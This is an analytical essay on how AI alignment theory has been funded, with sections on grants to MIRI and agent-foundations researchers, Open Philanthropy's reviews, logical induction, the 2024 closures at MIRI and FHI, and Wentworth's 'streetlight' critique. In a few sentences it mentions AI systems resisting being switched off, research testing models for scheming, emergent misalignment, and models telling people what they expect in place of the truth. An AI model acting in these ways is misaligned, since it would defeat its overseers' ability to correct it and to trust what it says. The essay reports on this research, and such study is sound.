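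Kosoy's two grants, from late 2020 and April 2023, covered a similar period. In September 2022, Wentworth received $180,000 for one year, about five times his 2021 grant. The LTFF came close to giving these three researchers long-term support, although none of them could count on the next grant until it arrived. All three had a body of public work before their largest awards. Altair, by contrast, received $8,000 from the same fund.

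### Should funders spend more freely on theory?

Funders could give money to more theorists and select them less carefully. Wentworth, who had benefited from careful selection, opposed the most extreme version of this. When a reader of his July 2023 post suggested seeking public money for alignment, he answered that he would prefer no funding at all. He argued that the typical researcher, more than the best one, determines which ideas spread in a field. If a government spent $100 billion on alignment, people with useless projects would soon be the majority and would then advise on the next grants. Cancer research can tolerate some of this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, but alignment researchers have no equivalent.

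His critics doubted that existing funders chose much better. One, who had talked to grantmakers, thought they relied mostly on superficial signs of quality and that distributing money more evenly might work almost as well. The same critic cited France, where the state pays for unusually many permanent academic posts and mathematicians have won 13 of 66 Fields Medals. Another reader replied that mathematicians can check a proof, but the mathematics in an alignment paper may be valid and still have nothing to do with real AI systems.

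Agent-foundations researchers have argued more narrowly about whether grantmakers should support unknown young people who want a chance to prove themselves. One researcher had often found that newcomers misunderstood the results they tried to use, and thought they first needed to understand earlier research deeply. Another thought most of that research was unnecessary and cared more about whether newcomers kept asking why a question mattered. This second researcher still believed that most people who study the existing work miss its main lessons.

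The case for small trial grants depends on what the funder can learn from them. Suppose a funder gives ten unknown theorists $40,000 each, and one of them is exceptional. If competent readers can identify that person after a year, the funder has spent $400,000 to find someone worth supporting for a decade. If they can't, the funder must renew everyone, renew at random, or choose whoever has the most presentable results. Habryka's account of Kosoy's grant suggests that such readers were scarce even for a researcher who had been publishing for years, and a funder making many trial grants would need many more of them.

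## Long-term funding of one institute: MIRI and agent foundations

A salaried theorist at an institute does not have to persuade a grantmaker every six months. The institute's leaders raise the money and decide whose work to continue, so they do most of the evaluation. Donors can pay for this with core funding, which supports an organisation's general work rather than a named project. The longest trial of this arrangement in agent foundations was at MIRI, which employed people to work in the field for about eleven years.

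MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For several years its staff mainly wrote about the dangers of advanced AI, talked to influential people and helped run the Singularity Summit conference. In 2013 they renamed the institute MIRI and turned to technical research, and in 2014 they published an agenda for agent foundations. The team pursuing that agenda left MIRI at the end of June 2024.

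### From small donors to one large one

In 2015 MIRI spent $1.65 million and took in slightly less. A good part of its income came from individuals. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, executive director Nate Soares (2015) reported gifts of $631,957 from 263 people. The next year MIRI set a goal of $750,000 and raised $589,248 from 251 donors, an average of about $2,350 each (MIRI, 2016). The total nearly doubled in the final week. In *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), MIRI's staff guessed that more people than expected were waiting until the end of the year to decide. Gifts in November and December made up the $160,000 shortfall.

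Those 251 people gave more than Open Philanthropy, whose first grant to MIRI that year was $500,000. Soares told Open Philanthropy that with a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would stop spending extra time on fundraising. That budget would pay for nine core researchers and four to eight supporting ones. Open Philanthropy's later grants took MIRI past that level.

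| Open Philanthropy grant for general support | Amount | Years | Average per year | Main reason published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 | MIRI might be right, and few others did such work |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 | $1,250,000 | One very favourable expert review |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 | $1,326,250 | Average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 | $3,851,875 | Average of a committee's votes |

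The four grants total $14.6 million and cover overlapping periods. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2020) expected the last grant, plus money still due from 2019, to cover about 60 per cent of its spending in 2020 and 2021. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives a lower figure for that grant, $6,243,750, because it counts only the part from Open Philanthropy's main funders.

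Individuals also kept giving. In December 2017, one supporter gave $367,575, and three professional poker players matched other people's donations up to $300,000, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). MIRI (2024) put its yearly spending between 2019 and 2023 at $5.4 million to $7.7 million, three to five times its 2015 spending.

### Logical induction

The best-known theorem from these years concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Ordinary probability theory deals well with ignorance of facts, such as tomorrow's weather, but badly with ignorance of what follows from known facts. The axioms of arithmetic determine every digit of π, so a reasoner who follows the usual rules must give each possible value of a digit a probability of 0 or 1, even if the digit is so far out that nobody could compute it. A sensible person would give each value one chance in ten. An AI system faces the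 same problem when predicting what a complicated program, perhaps its own successor, will do, because the answer follows from the code but may take too long to derive.

In 2016 MIRI's researchers had two papers that each dealt with part of this problem. One showed how to respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn from patterns, so that a reasoner who has seen enough digits of π considers a distant digit as likely to be 5 as 3. The simple methods for these two tasks were incompatible. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues then found a way to do both, which they called logical induction.

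"Logical Induction" assigns probabilities to mathematical statements using a method that works like a betting market. On each day *n*, a ticket that pays 1 if the statement φ proves true has a price P*ₙ*(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of φ. The market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

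The ban on unlimited profits enforces both logical consistency and learning from patterns. Suppose the market prices a statement at 0.30 and its negation at 0.60. A trader who buys one ticket of each pays 0.90 and will eventually collect 1. If such mispricing continued forever, the trader's profits would have no limit, so it must eventually stop in a market that meets the criterion. Now suppose the market keeps charging 0.15 for tickets that each pay 1 if a given distant digit of π is 7. A trader who sells these tickets pays out on about one in ten, and so gains 0.05 per ticket on average. The price has to settle near 0.10, unless some trader has a fast way to compute the digits.

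Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer could in principle run such a market, but the computation would be far too slow for practical use. MIRI did not regard slowness as a serious fault. When a reviewer complained that the method in one of the two earlier papers took exponential time, Soares replied that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning could not be computed at all, so a slow computation was progress.

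The way this result came about is the best argument for core funding in MIRI's history. Soares found neither of the two earlier papers particularly compelling on its own, but he was interested in how their methods clashed. A funder paying for one project at a time could easily have stopped funding the work after reading either paper.

### Embedded agency

The other sample describes what researchers do not understand. Standard theories of rational choice fit a Go program such as AlphaGo, which chooses moves on a board that is much simpler than the program and does not contain it. A robot planning its day, by contrast, is part of the world it plans for and much smaller than that world. In work they called embedded agency, MIRI's researchers asked how the theories have to change for an agent that has no sharp boundary with its surroundings, cannot hold a complete model of them, has to reason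 about itself, and may contain parts that work against one another.

It is unclear even how such an agent should make a choice. Two copies of one program might play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Because the copies are identical, they will make the same choice, so each has good reason to cooperate. To work this out, a copy has to compare what would follow from cooperating with what would follow from betrayal. But a deterministic program can give only one output here, and the other is logically impossible. The program therefore needs a way to reason about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Soares thought this probably required a theory of uncertainty about mathematics, and by 2016 the work on logical induction had suggested some new ideas, all at an early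 stage.

Mathematicians can check the proof that logical induction works, but they can't check embedded agency that way, because its value depends on whether later researchers find that it identifies the right problems. MIRI valued both as "deconfusion", which Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He compared it to the history of infinity, a topic that confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse an ordinary student today. The comparison explains what MIRI wanted, but we now know that the mathematics of infinity succeeded, while a donor in 2016 had to judge whether MIRI's new concepts would succeed in a similar way.

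### The 2016 review from the applicant's side

Open Philanthropy's advisers and outside reviewers judged that MIRI had made limited progress, but the work they saw depended partly on how the papers were selected. Open Philanthropy had asked for recent papers, preferably by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add and to avoid papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write. Logical induction, the most important of the five results, had no outside reviewer. MIRI had not written it up and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it.

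Before the reviews came in, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his forecasts of how the outside reviewers would react:

| Paper | Good | Indifferent | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* (respecting logical relations) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (learning from patterns) | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| *Optimal Predictors* (Kosoy's unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% |
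| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (a theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs) | 10% | 65% | 25% |

He expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct without seeing whether it was hard or what problem it was meant to solve. The overall verdict, "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", was close to this. The paper on the theorem prover did better, though he had given it only a 10 per cent chance of a good review. According to Open Philanthropy, the paper's outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. But Soares recalled that the paper didn't mention the AI motivation at all, so a reader could admire it without learning anything about its value for safety.

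Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had argued beforehand that technical difficulty was the wrong thing to look for. He expected any idea that ended up making a real system safe to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, that would seem obvious to a reviewer who had never struggled with the problem. He saw complicated proofs as a sign that researchers were still searching for the right idea. If he was right, reviewers who reward hard mathematics will prefer the less useful results. But the same argument can be used to defend weak work, because a trivial idea also looks obvious.

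The advisers' deeper doubt was whether the research was relevant. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. One of them expected real agents to use logic when it was convenient but to reason mostly by rules of thumb, which would make the paradoxes of self-reference unimportant. Soares (2016) answered in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. Another adviser pointed out that a system could miss whole classes of patterns and still be safe, as long as it estimated its own uncertainty accurately.

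Soares thought the two sides agreed on more than it seemed. Neither expected people to have a thorough theoretical understanding of the first AI systems smarter than humans. They disagreed on two questions that a closer reading of MIRI's papers could not settle: how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

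A critic later argued that MIRI had chosen badly by submitting papers that did not show much when people already doubted its technical quality. A MIRI employee replied that the papers illustrated the two approaches behind logical induction, and that Open Philanthropy's review had left out the one paper MIRI wrote for academic readers, on how agents can learn to predict one another. Soares had given that paper at least a 40 per cent chance of a good outside review. The criticism still seems fair for *Inductive Coherence* and its companion, because they were interesting mainly for a connection that most of the reviewers had not heard about.

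After its review, Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose the amount it thought would best signal its attitude, and counted part of the money as compensation for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. It also worried about MIRI's lack of experience with machine learning and about MIRI's undiplomatic manner, which Open Philanthropy believed had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole subject.

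### One favourable opinion

Thirteen months later, Open Philanthropy raised its yearly support to two and a half times the earlier amount. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) gave two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had since made more grants in the field, so a large one would no longer look like a special endorsement. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in the field, and was rated as outstanding by at least one of its close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work.

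Its own advisers' views still left the funder sceptical on balance, but it was now much more confident that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. A funder that seeks a few great successes can support a project on that basis without believing that it will probably succeed.

How much weight a funder should give one enthusiastic judge depends on how many judges it asked. Suppose the research has a 10 per cent chance of being valuable, which was roughly Dewey's estimate. Suppose also that a good judge would be enthusiastic 40 per cent of the time if the research is valuable and 5 per cent of the time if it is not (these two figures are invented). If the funder asks one such judge, who is enthusiastic, the chance rises from 10 to 47 per cent. If it asks ten independent judges and only one is enthusiastic, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, because the other nine judges'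 lack of enthusiasm is evidence against the research.

Open Philanthropy's decision therefore makes sense only if the new reviewer was a much better judge of this research than the earlier reviewers, or if the earlier reviewers' lack of enthusiasm meant little. It had some grounds for believing each, since it listed the new reviewer's qualifications and MIRI had predicted the earlier reaction. The new reviewer had also assessed a better result than they had. But Open Philanthropy did not publish the review or the reviewer's name, so other donors had to take its word for this. Dewey, writing the same year, had thought MIRI was already about the right size to show whether the research mattered.

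### The largest grants and the shortest explanations

For the 2019 and 2020 grants, Open Philanthropy left the decision to a small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read and discussed material from several organisations, then each proposed how to divide a fixed budget among those organisations. They could also vote to save some of the money. Each organisation received the average of the members' figures, so one enthusiastic member could raise a grant without convincing the others. Suppose four members would give an organisation $3 million and a fifth would give it $13 million. It would receive $5 million, whereas a majority vote would have produced $3 million.

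Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) acknowledges that the funder was not overseeing or vetting these organisations as closely as it would like. It adds that individual donors sometimes seemed to think the funder's investigations had gone deeper than they had. Anyone who took the $7.7 million grant as an assessment of MIRI's mathematics would have made this mistake.

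Open Philanthropy had planned a more thorough reassessment two years after its first grant, but its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) describes no such reassessment. It refers to earlier accounts of the pros and cons and explains that the committee set the amount. The 2020 page does the same. The committee may have discussed the research in detail, but it published nothing that shows whether it did.

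### Research that outsiders could not read

By then much of MIRI's work was no longer available for review. In 2017 it had started a second line of research, which *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) presented as an addition to agent foundations. Soares described the new work in November 2018, but only in outline. Researchers were building software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. One of their aims was to find a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure of small repeated corrections developers use to train neural networks. The replacement would be transparent from the start, so that people could see what a system built on it was trying to do.

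The new research also required different staff. Agent foundations had depended on an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas Soares now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. He wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die soon, but conceded that most outsiders would probably see no practical interest in it and that people would have to recognise progress mainly through abstract arguments.

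He announced at the same time that MIRI would keep its results private by default. Staff would publish a result only after an explicit decision, usually because they expected a particular benefit for safety. MIRI had already tried to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed the step, if only because others could learn from its consequences. OpenAI had said that it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons.

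The policy made MIRI even harder to evaluate. Its largest increase in support up to then came because one respected researcher read a paper and liked it, and no outside researcher could do the same for private work. Outsiders also could not find errors in it or build on it. For this reason, one commentator wanted MIRI to publish at least a few clear results over the following years. The effect went beyond one institute, because *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018) describes MIRI as the largest group devoted purely to existential risk from AI.

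MIRI opened a fundraiser four days after announcing its secrecy policy. It raised $946,981 from 345 people, about 60 per cent more than in 2016, but missed a second target of $1.2 million (MIRI 2018). Open Philanthropy's two committee grants followed. Donors therefore kept funding MIRI despite the secrecy, at least in the short term, but they were relying on the staff's reputation and earlier results.

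### "Largely failed"

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He was not certain why it had failed. The admission was unusually frank for an organisation that depended on donations. But because the work was private, outsiders could not judge whether the idea was unsound, the team had carried it out badly, or the leaders had given up too early.

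Soares was talking about the push that began in 2017, but readers have sometimes taken his statement to cover agent foundations as well. A MIRI employee corrected one of them, explaining that the institute was cutting back the newer research, not the older programme. Some of the older programme had remained public. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), posted on LessWrong, named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting work MIRI had published that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe the different places to draw the line between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot fully describe the world.

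The failure still changed the theorists' position, because MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their favourite approach and were looking for another. MIRI had enough money not to hold a fundraiser that winter, and major gifts in 2020 and 2021 funded it for several more years. MIRI later said that it began cutting back its alignment research as a whole in late 2020 and 2021.

### The closing of the team

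In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, published a strategy that reversed the priorities of 2013. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, so its main aims were now to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans and to explain the danger to the public. Research remained an objective, but Bourgon expected it to be a lower priority than policy and communications.

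The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, meaning that MIRI would receive donations for the group and handle its administration. The group would have had its own restricted funds, as AI Impacts, which MIRI also sponsored, already did. The leaders decided to part ways with the team instead. A staff member explained that the leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the staff member personally thought it better for the programme to exist than not.

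MIRI could have paid a few theorists if its leaders had wanted to. That December it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than planned, and its investments had done well. Earlier in the year it had expected to fall below its usual minimum of two years' reserves, so when its leaders made the decision, they may have thought they had somewhat less money than they did. Even so, they were hiring for communications and policy, and forecast higher spending in 2025 than in 2024.

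Open Philanthropy and hundreds of smaller donors had supported MIRI in general, which allowed its staff to pursue a theory for years without having to promise results. But core funding also allowed MIRI to spend its reserves on something else, which was a weakness for the people who had benefited from it. Outside funders had been sceptical of agent foundations for much of the decade but had kept paying. The programme lost its place at MIRI when the people inside the institute stopped believing in it.

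Some supporters came to think that the separation might help the theorists. One, who had drafted but not published an open letter against the closure, talked to the team and concluded that the researchers would be better off with their own budget and agenda than in an organisation with little hope for their work. Another thought an independent group could approach funders who disliked MIRI's politics. Both arguments depended on such funders appearing and on somebody building the new organisation.

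### What a pause would be for

Other readers thought the decision made little sense on MIRI's own terms. A pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time. If governments halted AI for ten or twenty years, theorists would have a chance to finish work that takes that long. One objector therefore could not see why MIRI refused even to sponsor research on a problem it believed humanity had to solve eventually.

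A second reader argued that the aim should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate at which researchers gain useful insights. On that view, making a pause 50% longer brings no benefit if research slows by a third during it, and a pause with no research at all is worth very little.

The MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders had lost confidence in agent foundations in particular. They were open to any project that looked promising, including alignment work that would be useful only if a pause took place. This reply is consistent with the formula, since someone who expects almost no insights from a programme will gain little by running it for longer.

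The leaders also had low expectations because Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to use a pause to enhance human intelligence first, then leave the problem to the resulting smarter people. If they are right, today's theorists have little chance of success however long they are given. The first objector had already answered that those smarter people would presumably want to inherit as much earlier work as possible. Whether that work would save them any time depends on whether agent foundations researchers have been working on the right questions, which Open Philanthropy's advisers and MIRI had disagreed about in 2016.

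In December 2024, MIRI still held that alignment research, its own and others', had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, though it continued to support some of it. It did not know how many funders of its theoretical work would also fund its new campaign, but it thought the campaign might be easier to fund because the case for it was simpler and less technical. In 2025 it opened its first fundraiser since 2019.

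## How far conceptual research shrank in 2023 and 2024, and why

MIRI's decision to part with its theorists was one of several setbacks for conceptual alignment research within about two years. The FTX Future Fund had collapsed, the Long-Term Future Fund had nearly run out of money, and the University of Oxford had closed the Future of Humanity Institute. Meanwhile, the rest of AI safety was growing quickly. Conceptual research became a smaller share of the field, but whether it shrank in absolute terms is less clear because nobody kept a consistent count.

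### What the yearly reviews can measure

The closest thing to a census is the yearly review of technical AI safety that Arb Research, a small consultancy, began publishing in 2023. The reviewers sort current work into research agendas, list recent papers and posts for each agenda, and sometimes guess how many people work on it.

In 2023 the reviewers' guesses for the theoretical agendas added up to about 70 full-time researchers, not counting ARC's theorists. That total was generous because it included 11 people at Conjecture, a company that wanted to build AI systems that reason in human-like ways. Vanessa Kosoy's and John Wentworth's agendas had about two people each, and Tamsin Leake's group Orthogonal had about three. The reviewers guessed that 80 people worked on the most ambitious kind of interpretability and just over 60 on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do. *Shallow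 review of technical AI safety, 2024* raised the figure for evaluations to more than 100.

Adding up the papers and posts listed in the 2025 review gives a rough picture of the field after the contraction:

| Area | Papers and posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 202 | 24% |
| Evaluations and attempts to break models | 183 | 22% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Alignment of many agents or of whole societies | 62 | 8% |
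| Everything else | 314 | 38% |

Some items appear in more than one place. Of the 65 items in *Theory*, 30 belong to the agendas closest to agent foundations: 10 on agent foundations in general, 10 on natural abstractions, 6 on Kosoy's mathematics and 4 on "tiling agents", the problem of how an agent could modify itself without losing its goals. Sparse coding, a single family of interpretability methods, has 44 items.

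Comparing these numbers with those in earlier editions would be misleading. The review grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, while Arb estimates that the field grew by around 20 per cent a year, or 44 per cent over two years. If that is right, most of the increase came from more thorough searching, including a systematic search for academic alignment papers. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture legible work. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reported that three papers in one entry had invented titles, apparently produced by a language model used in compiling the list. A few such errors would matter little for interpretability but a lot for an agenda with four papers.

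If the field grows by 20 per cent a year and the number of conceptual researchers stays the same, their share of the field shrinks. A share of 10 per cent, for example, would fall to about 7 per cent in two years.

Forum posts give another rough measure. LessWrong's list of posts about agent foundations has roughly 28 from 2023, 23 from 2024 and 44 from 2025 with a score of at least 20. Some of the 2025 posts are tutorials or fellowship announcements, and people can write posts without being paid. Still, interest seems to have dipped in 2024 and then recovered. Abram Demski, a former MIRI theorist, wrote in 2025 that he and his colleagues seemed to have reached common ground after years of drifting apart.

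There is even less information about funding. Arb does not collect public funding figures. Its reviewers guessed in 2023 that evaluations had about $20 million, not counting new government efforts. They put Orthogonal's funding at $438,000 or more, and that of two smaller theoretical projects at less than $100,000 combined. They also estimated that one plan for AI systems with mathematical guarantees had very roughly £50 million, with the British state among its backers. Whether theory was poorly funded therefore depends on whether that plan counts as theory.

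The share of conceptual research almost certainly fell. The number of salaried jobs in agent foundations probably fell too, at least during 2024, because MIRI let its team go. The available counts do not show a lasting fall in the amount of work.

### Four causes

The programmes that closed or shrank did so for different reasons:

| Programme | Date | Main cause | Stated reason | Money in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
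| FTX Future Fund | November 2022 | Loss of money | The exchange that paid for it collapsed | None it could reliably pay out |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Summer 2023 | Loss of money | It had more good applications than it could afford | About $993,000 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | April 2024 | Conflict with its host | Its faculty did not renew staff contracts | Not allowed to raise more after 2020 |
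| MIRI's agent-foundations team | June 2024 | Loss of belief | Leaders had too little hope in the approach | $16 million expected at the end of the year |
| PIBBSS fellowship | 2024 | Loss of money and change of strategy | Donations fell far short, and leaders wanted theory tied to experiments | $51,000 from an appeal for at least $1.2 million |

The Long-Term Future Fund slowed down but survived until 2026, and PIBBSS later recovered. Refine had already finished its only cohort in 2022.

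The loss of money affected the whole field, but there is reason to expect that it hurt conceptual researchers most. In the first section's example, empirical and conceptual proposals are equally good on average, but the funder judges them by noisy scores, and the scores of conceptual proposals are much noisier. If the funder raises the expected quality it requires from 0.8 to 1.2, the proportion of empirical proposals that qualify falls by roughly half, from about 19 to 9 per cent, while the proportion of conceptual proposals falls by nine-tenths, from about 3.7 to 0.4 per cent. This happens even though the funder is as interested in theory as before, because it now has to be surer of each grant and the scores of conceptual proposals seldom give it enough confidence.

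Two decisions that were not directed against conceptual research may be the main way Open Philanthropy affected it. After the FTX collapse, Open Philanthropy publicly raised its standard for grants. In November 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on realistic tasks, and a theorist could not easily use that funding to pay for theory. Its staff may have lost interest in conceptual research for other reasons, but these announcements are not evidence of that.

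People outside MIRI also lost confidence in conceptual research. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one supporter of agent foundations argued that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed. The commenter thought this was a mistake, because any serious attempt at alignment depends on the broad aims of agent foundations. Outsiders had reason to take MIRI's pessimism seriously, since its leaders knew the work well and had once had strong incentives to defend it. But those leaders were pessimistic about nearly all alignment research, so their pessimism was weak evidence against theory in particular.

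PIBBSS changed its strategy partly in response to results. In a discussion of Ryan Kidd's *Why I funded PIBBSS*, one of the organisation's leaders wrote that the concrete research from its first two years had been somewhat disappointing. The leader was still optimistic about theory but had grown more confident that PIBBSS should connect it with practice.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Its researchers were among the first academics to work on the conceptual problems of advanced AI. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the argument that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong of the institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind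 published a mathematical account of agents that do not learn to resist interruption. Eric Drexler, also at the institute, argued in 2019 that advanced AI might arrive as a collection of limited services instead of a single agent.

The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and administration. Donors were willing to fund it. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13 million over three years, much of it conditional on the institute hiring successfully. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty barred it from hiring or raising money starting in 2020, so it could not replace people who left. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

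Anders Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005–2024* (2024). He blamed a slow conflict between an institute that wanted to move fast and a faculty with rigid rules. One administrator invented a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had taken to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also accepted some responsibility, writing that the institute had not put enough effort into university politics or good relations with the faculty.

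Oxford said only that the closure resulted from a review of how best to organise its research, so the detailed account comes from one side. Neither side attributed the closure to a lack of donors or to the quality of the research. One of the institute's groups, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent in 2021 and continued to grow after the institute closed.

Core funding let MIRI's own leaders decide the future of its theorists. At Oxford, much of that decision belonged to a faculty that had not chosen the institute's subject and had many other things to run. A larger grant would not have helped, because the institute was not allowed to spend it on hiring.

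### Wentworth's streetlight

These closures do not explain why so many newcomers chose empirical research. Wentworth proposed an explanation in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in an old joke who drops his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see. He took it as given that the field was doing this, referred doubters to other essays, and apologised for speculating about what his colleagues were thinking.

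Wentworth's main argument compares two imaginary graduates who each get a short grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem behind ARC's 2022 contest. She learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces small but tangible results, feels encouraged, and carries on with his funders' support. Wentworth thinks Bob is no closer to solving a problem that matters, but funders can see his results and cannot easily measure his effect on human survival.

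An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this process can work. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easier ones, and each year 30 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second have enough results to continue. After three years, about one person is still working on the hard problems and 26 on the easier ones. The result is the same whether or not the easier problems are the important ones, as Wentworth acknowledged. The calculation can therefore explain how a field changes without showing that the change is a mistake.

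Wentworth thought AI companies select ideas in a similar way, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI first will tend to adopt whichever theory of the danger makes racing look acceptable. There is some evidence that companies neglect certain subjects. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found few or no company papers in three areas, including "safety by design". It described the companies as unlikely to gain much more incentive to work on these areas, and warned that progress might be slow without money from governments, philanthropists or universities. The other two areas were largely empirical, so companies were not simply choosing experiments over theory.

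He also thought selection was only part of the explanation, because researchers turn away from hard problems before any funder intervenes. His third character, Carol, notices that tampering with a sensor can make some failures undetectable. She briefly wonders whether a solution could avoid relying on accurate sensors, can't see where to start, and returns to an easier problem. She then justifies the choice, perhaps by saying that the easier problem will help with near-term AI systems, which can solve the harder one later.

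Wentworth blamed recruitment for this. He wrote that student groups in the effective altruism movement had mainly brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, but that progress on the hardest problems took roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and let them form a largely separate community, and he named the ILIAD conference, a meeting for theorists, as a promising example.

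Some of the history in earlier sections fits Wentworth's account. When money was short, the Long-Term Future Fund gave low priority to a would-be theorist with few results, and PIBBSS's projects moved towards current models after PIBBSS asked for more visible output. But the same fund repeatedly supported Kosoy and Alexander Turner, although its main evaluator did not follow her agenda and disagreed with much of his. The account also does not explain the two closures of 2024. Oxford's faculty was not motivated by a preference for easier alignment problems. MIRI behaved like Alice, since its leaders concluded that they were not making enough progress and turned to policy while they still had money.

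### The case for going where progress is possible

A later reviewer of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was a sensible preference for solvable problems. The reviewer also said that the field, including many approaches in agent foundations, was growing every year, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of trainees at the MATS programme. Another objection was that most research in any field is poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. If so, a lot of unimportant empirical research would not show that alignment was in unusual trouble. A second reviewer found the essay insightful, especially on recruitment, but thought people could also do excellent work by following their curiosity, without always confronting the central problem.

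Even Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise the conference Wentworth admired, was uncomfortable with the essay. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns but thought it silly to dismiss nearly all mainstream research. He considered research on debate vitally important and sparse autoencoders exciting. He also thought alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour had probably influenced policy more than deeper science had.

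The most serious objection to Wentworth's plan is that physicists may seem good at hard problems partly because they can check their ideas against experiments and observations. Without such checks, they can argue for decades about whether a beautiful theory describes the world, as they have over string theory. The plan would recruit physicists for their success in a field with good feedback and put them to work in alignment theory, which has very little.

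Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related case against theory in 2023, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He respected ARC's founder Paul Christiano but was very sceptical of his mathematical work on heuristic arguments. Nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often crude tricks, and he expected alignment to progress the same way. By then, agent foundations had been MIRI's main subject for about a decade. It had produced logical induction and a clearer list of open problems, but no method that developers used to make a system safer.

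This record counts against theory, but only a little if its supporters never expected such a method so soon. Aschenbrenner's argument also relies on comparing two different tasks, making models more capable and making them honest. Developers can make a model more capable by trying many tricks and keeping the ones that raise a score, but they may have no score that separates honesty from telling people what they expect to hear. ARC used its diamond and human simulator to make this point.

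However, empirical researchers have taken up some questions that theorists used to work on. The 2025 review lists nine papers on finding knowledge inside a model that its answers do not reveal, which is a practical version of ARC's problem, and seven on testing leading models for scheming. It also lists 17 on emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to misbehave in one narrow task can make it misbehave much more widely. Some of the apparent contraction is therefore only a change in how the work is classified, since the theorists' share falls when other researchers learn to test the theorists' questions.

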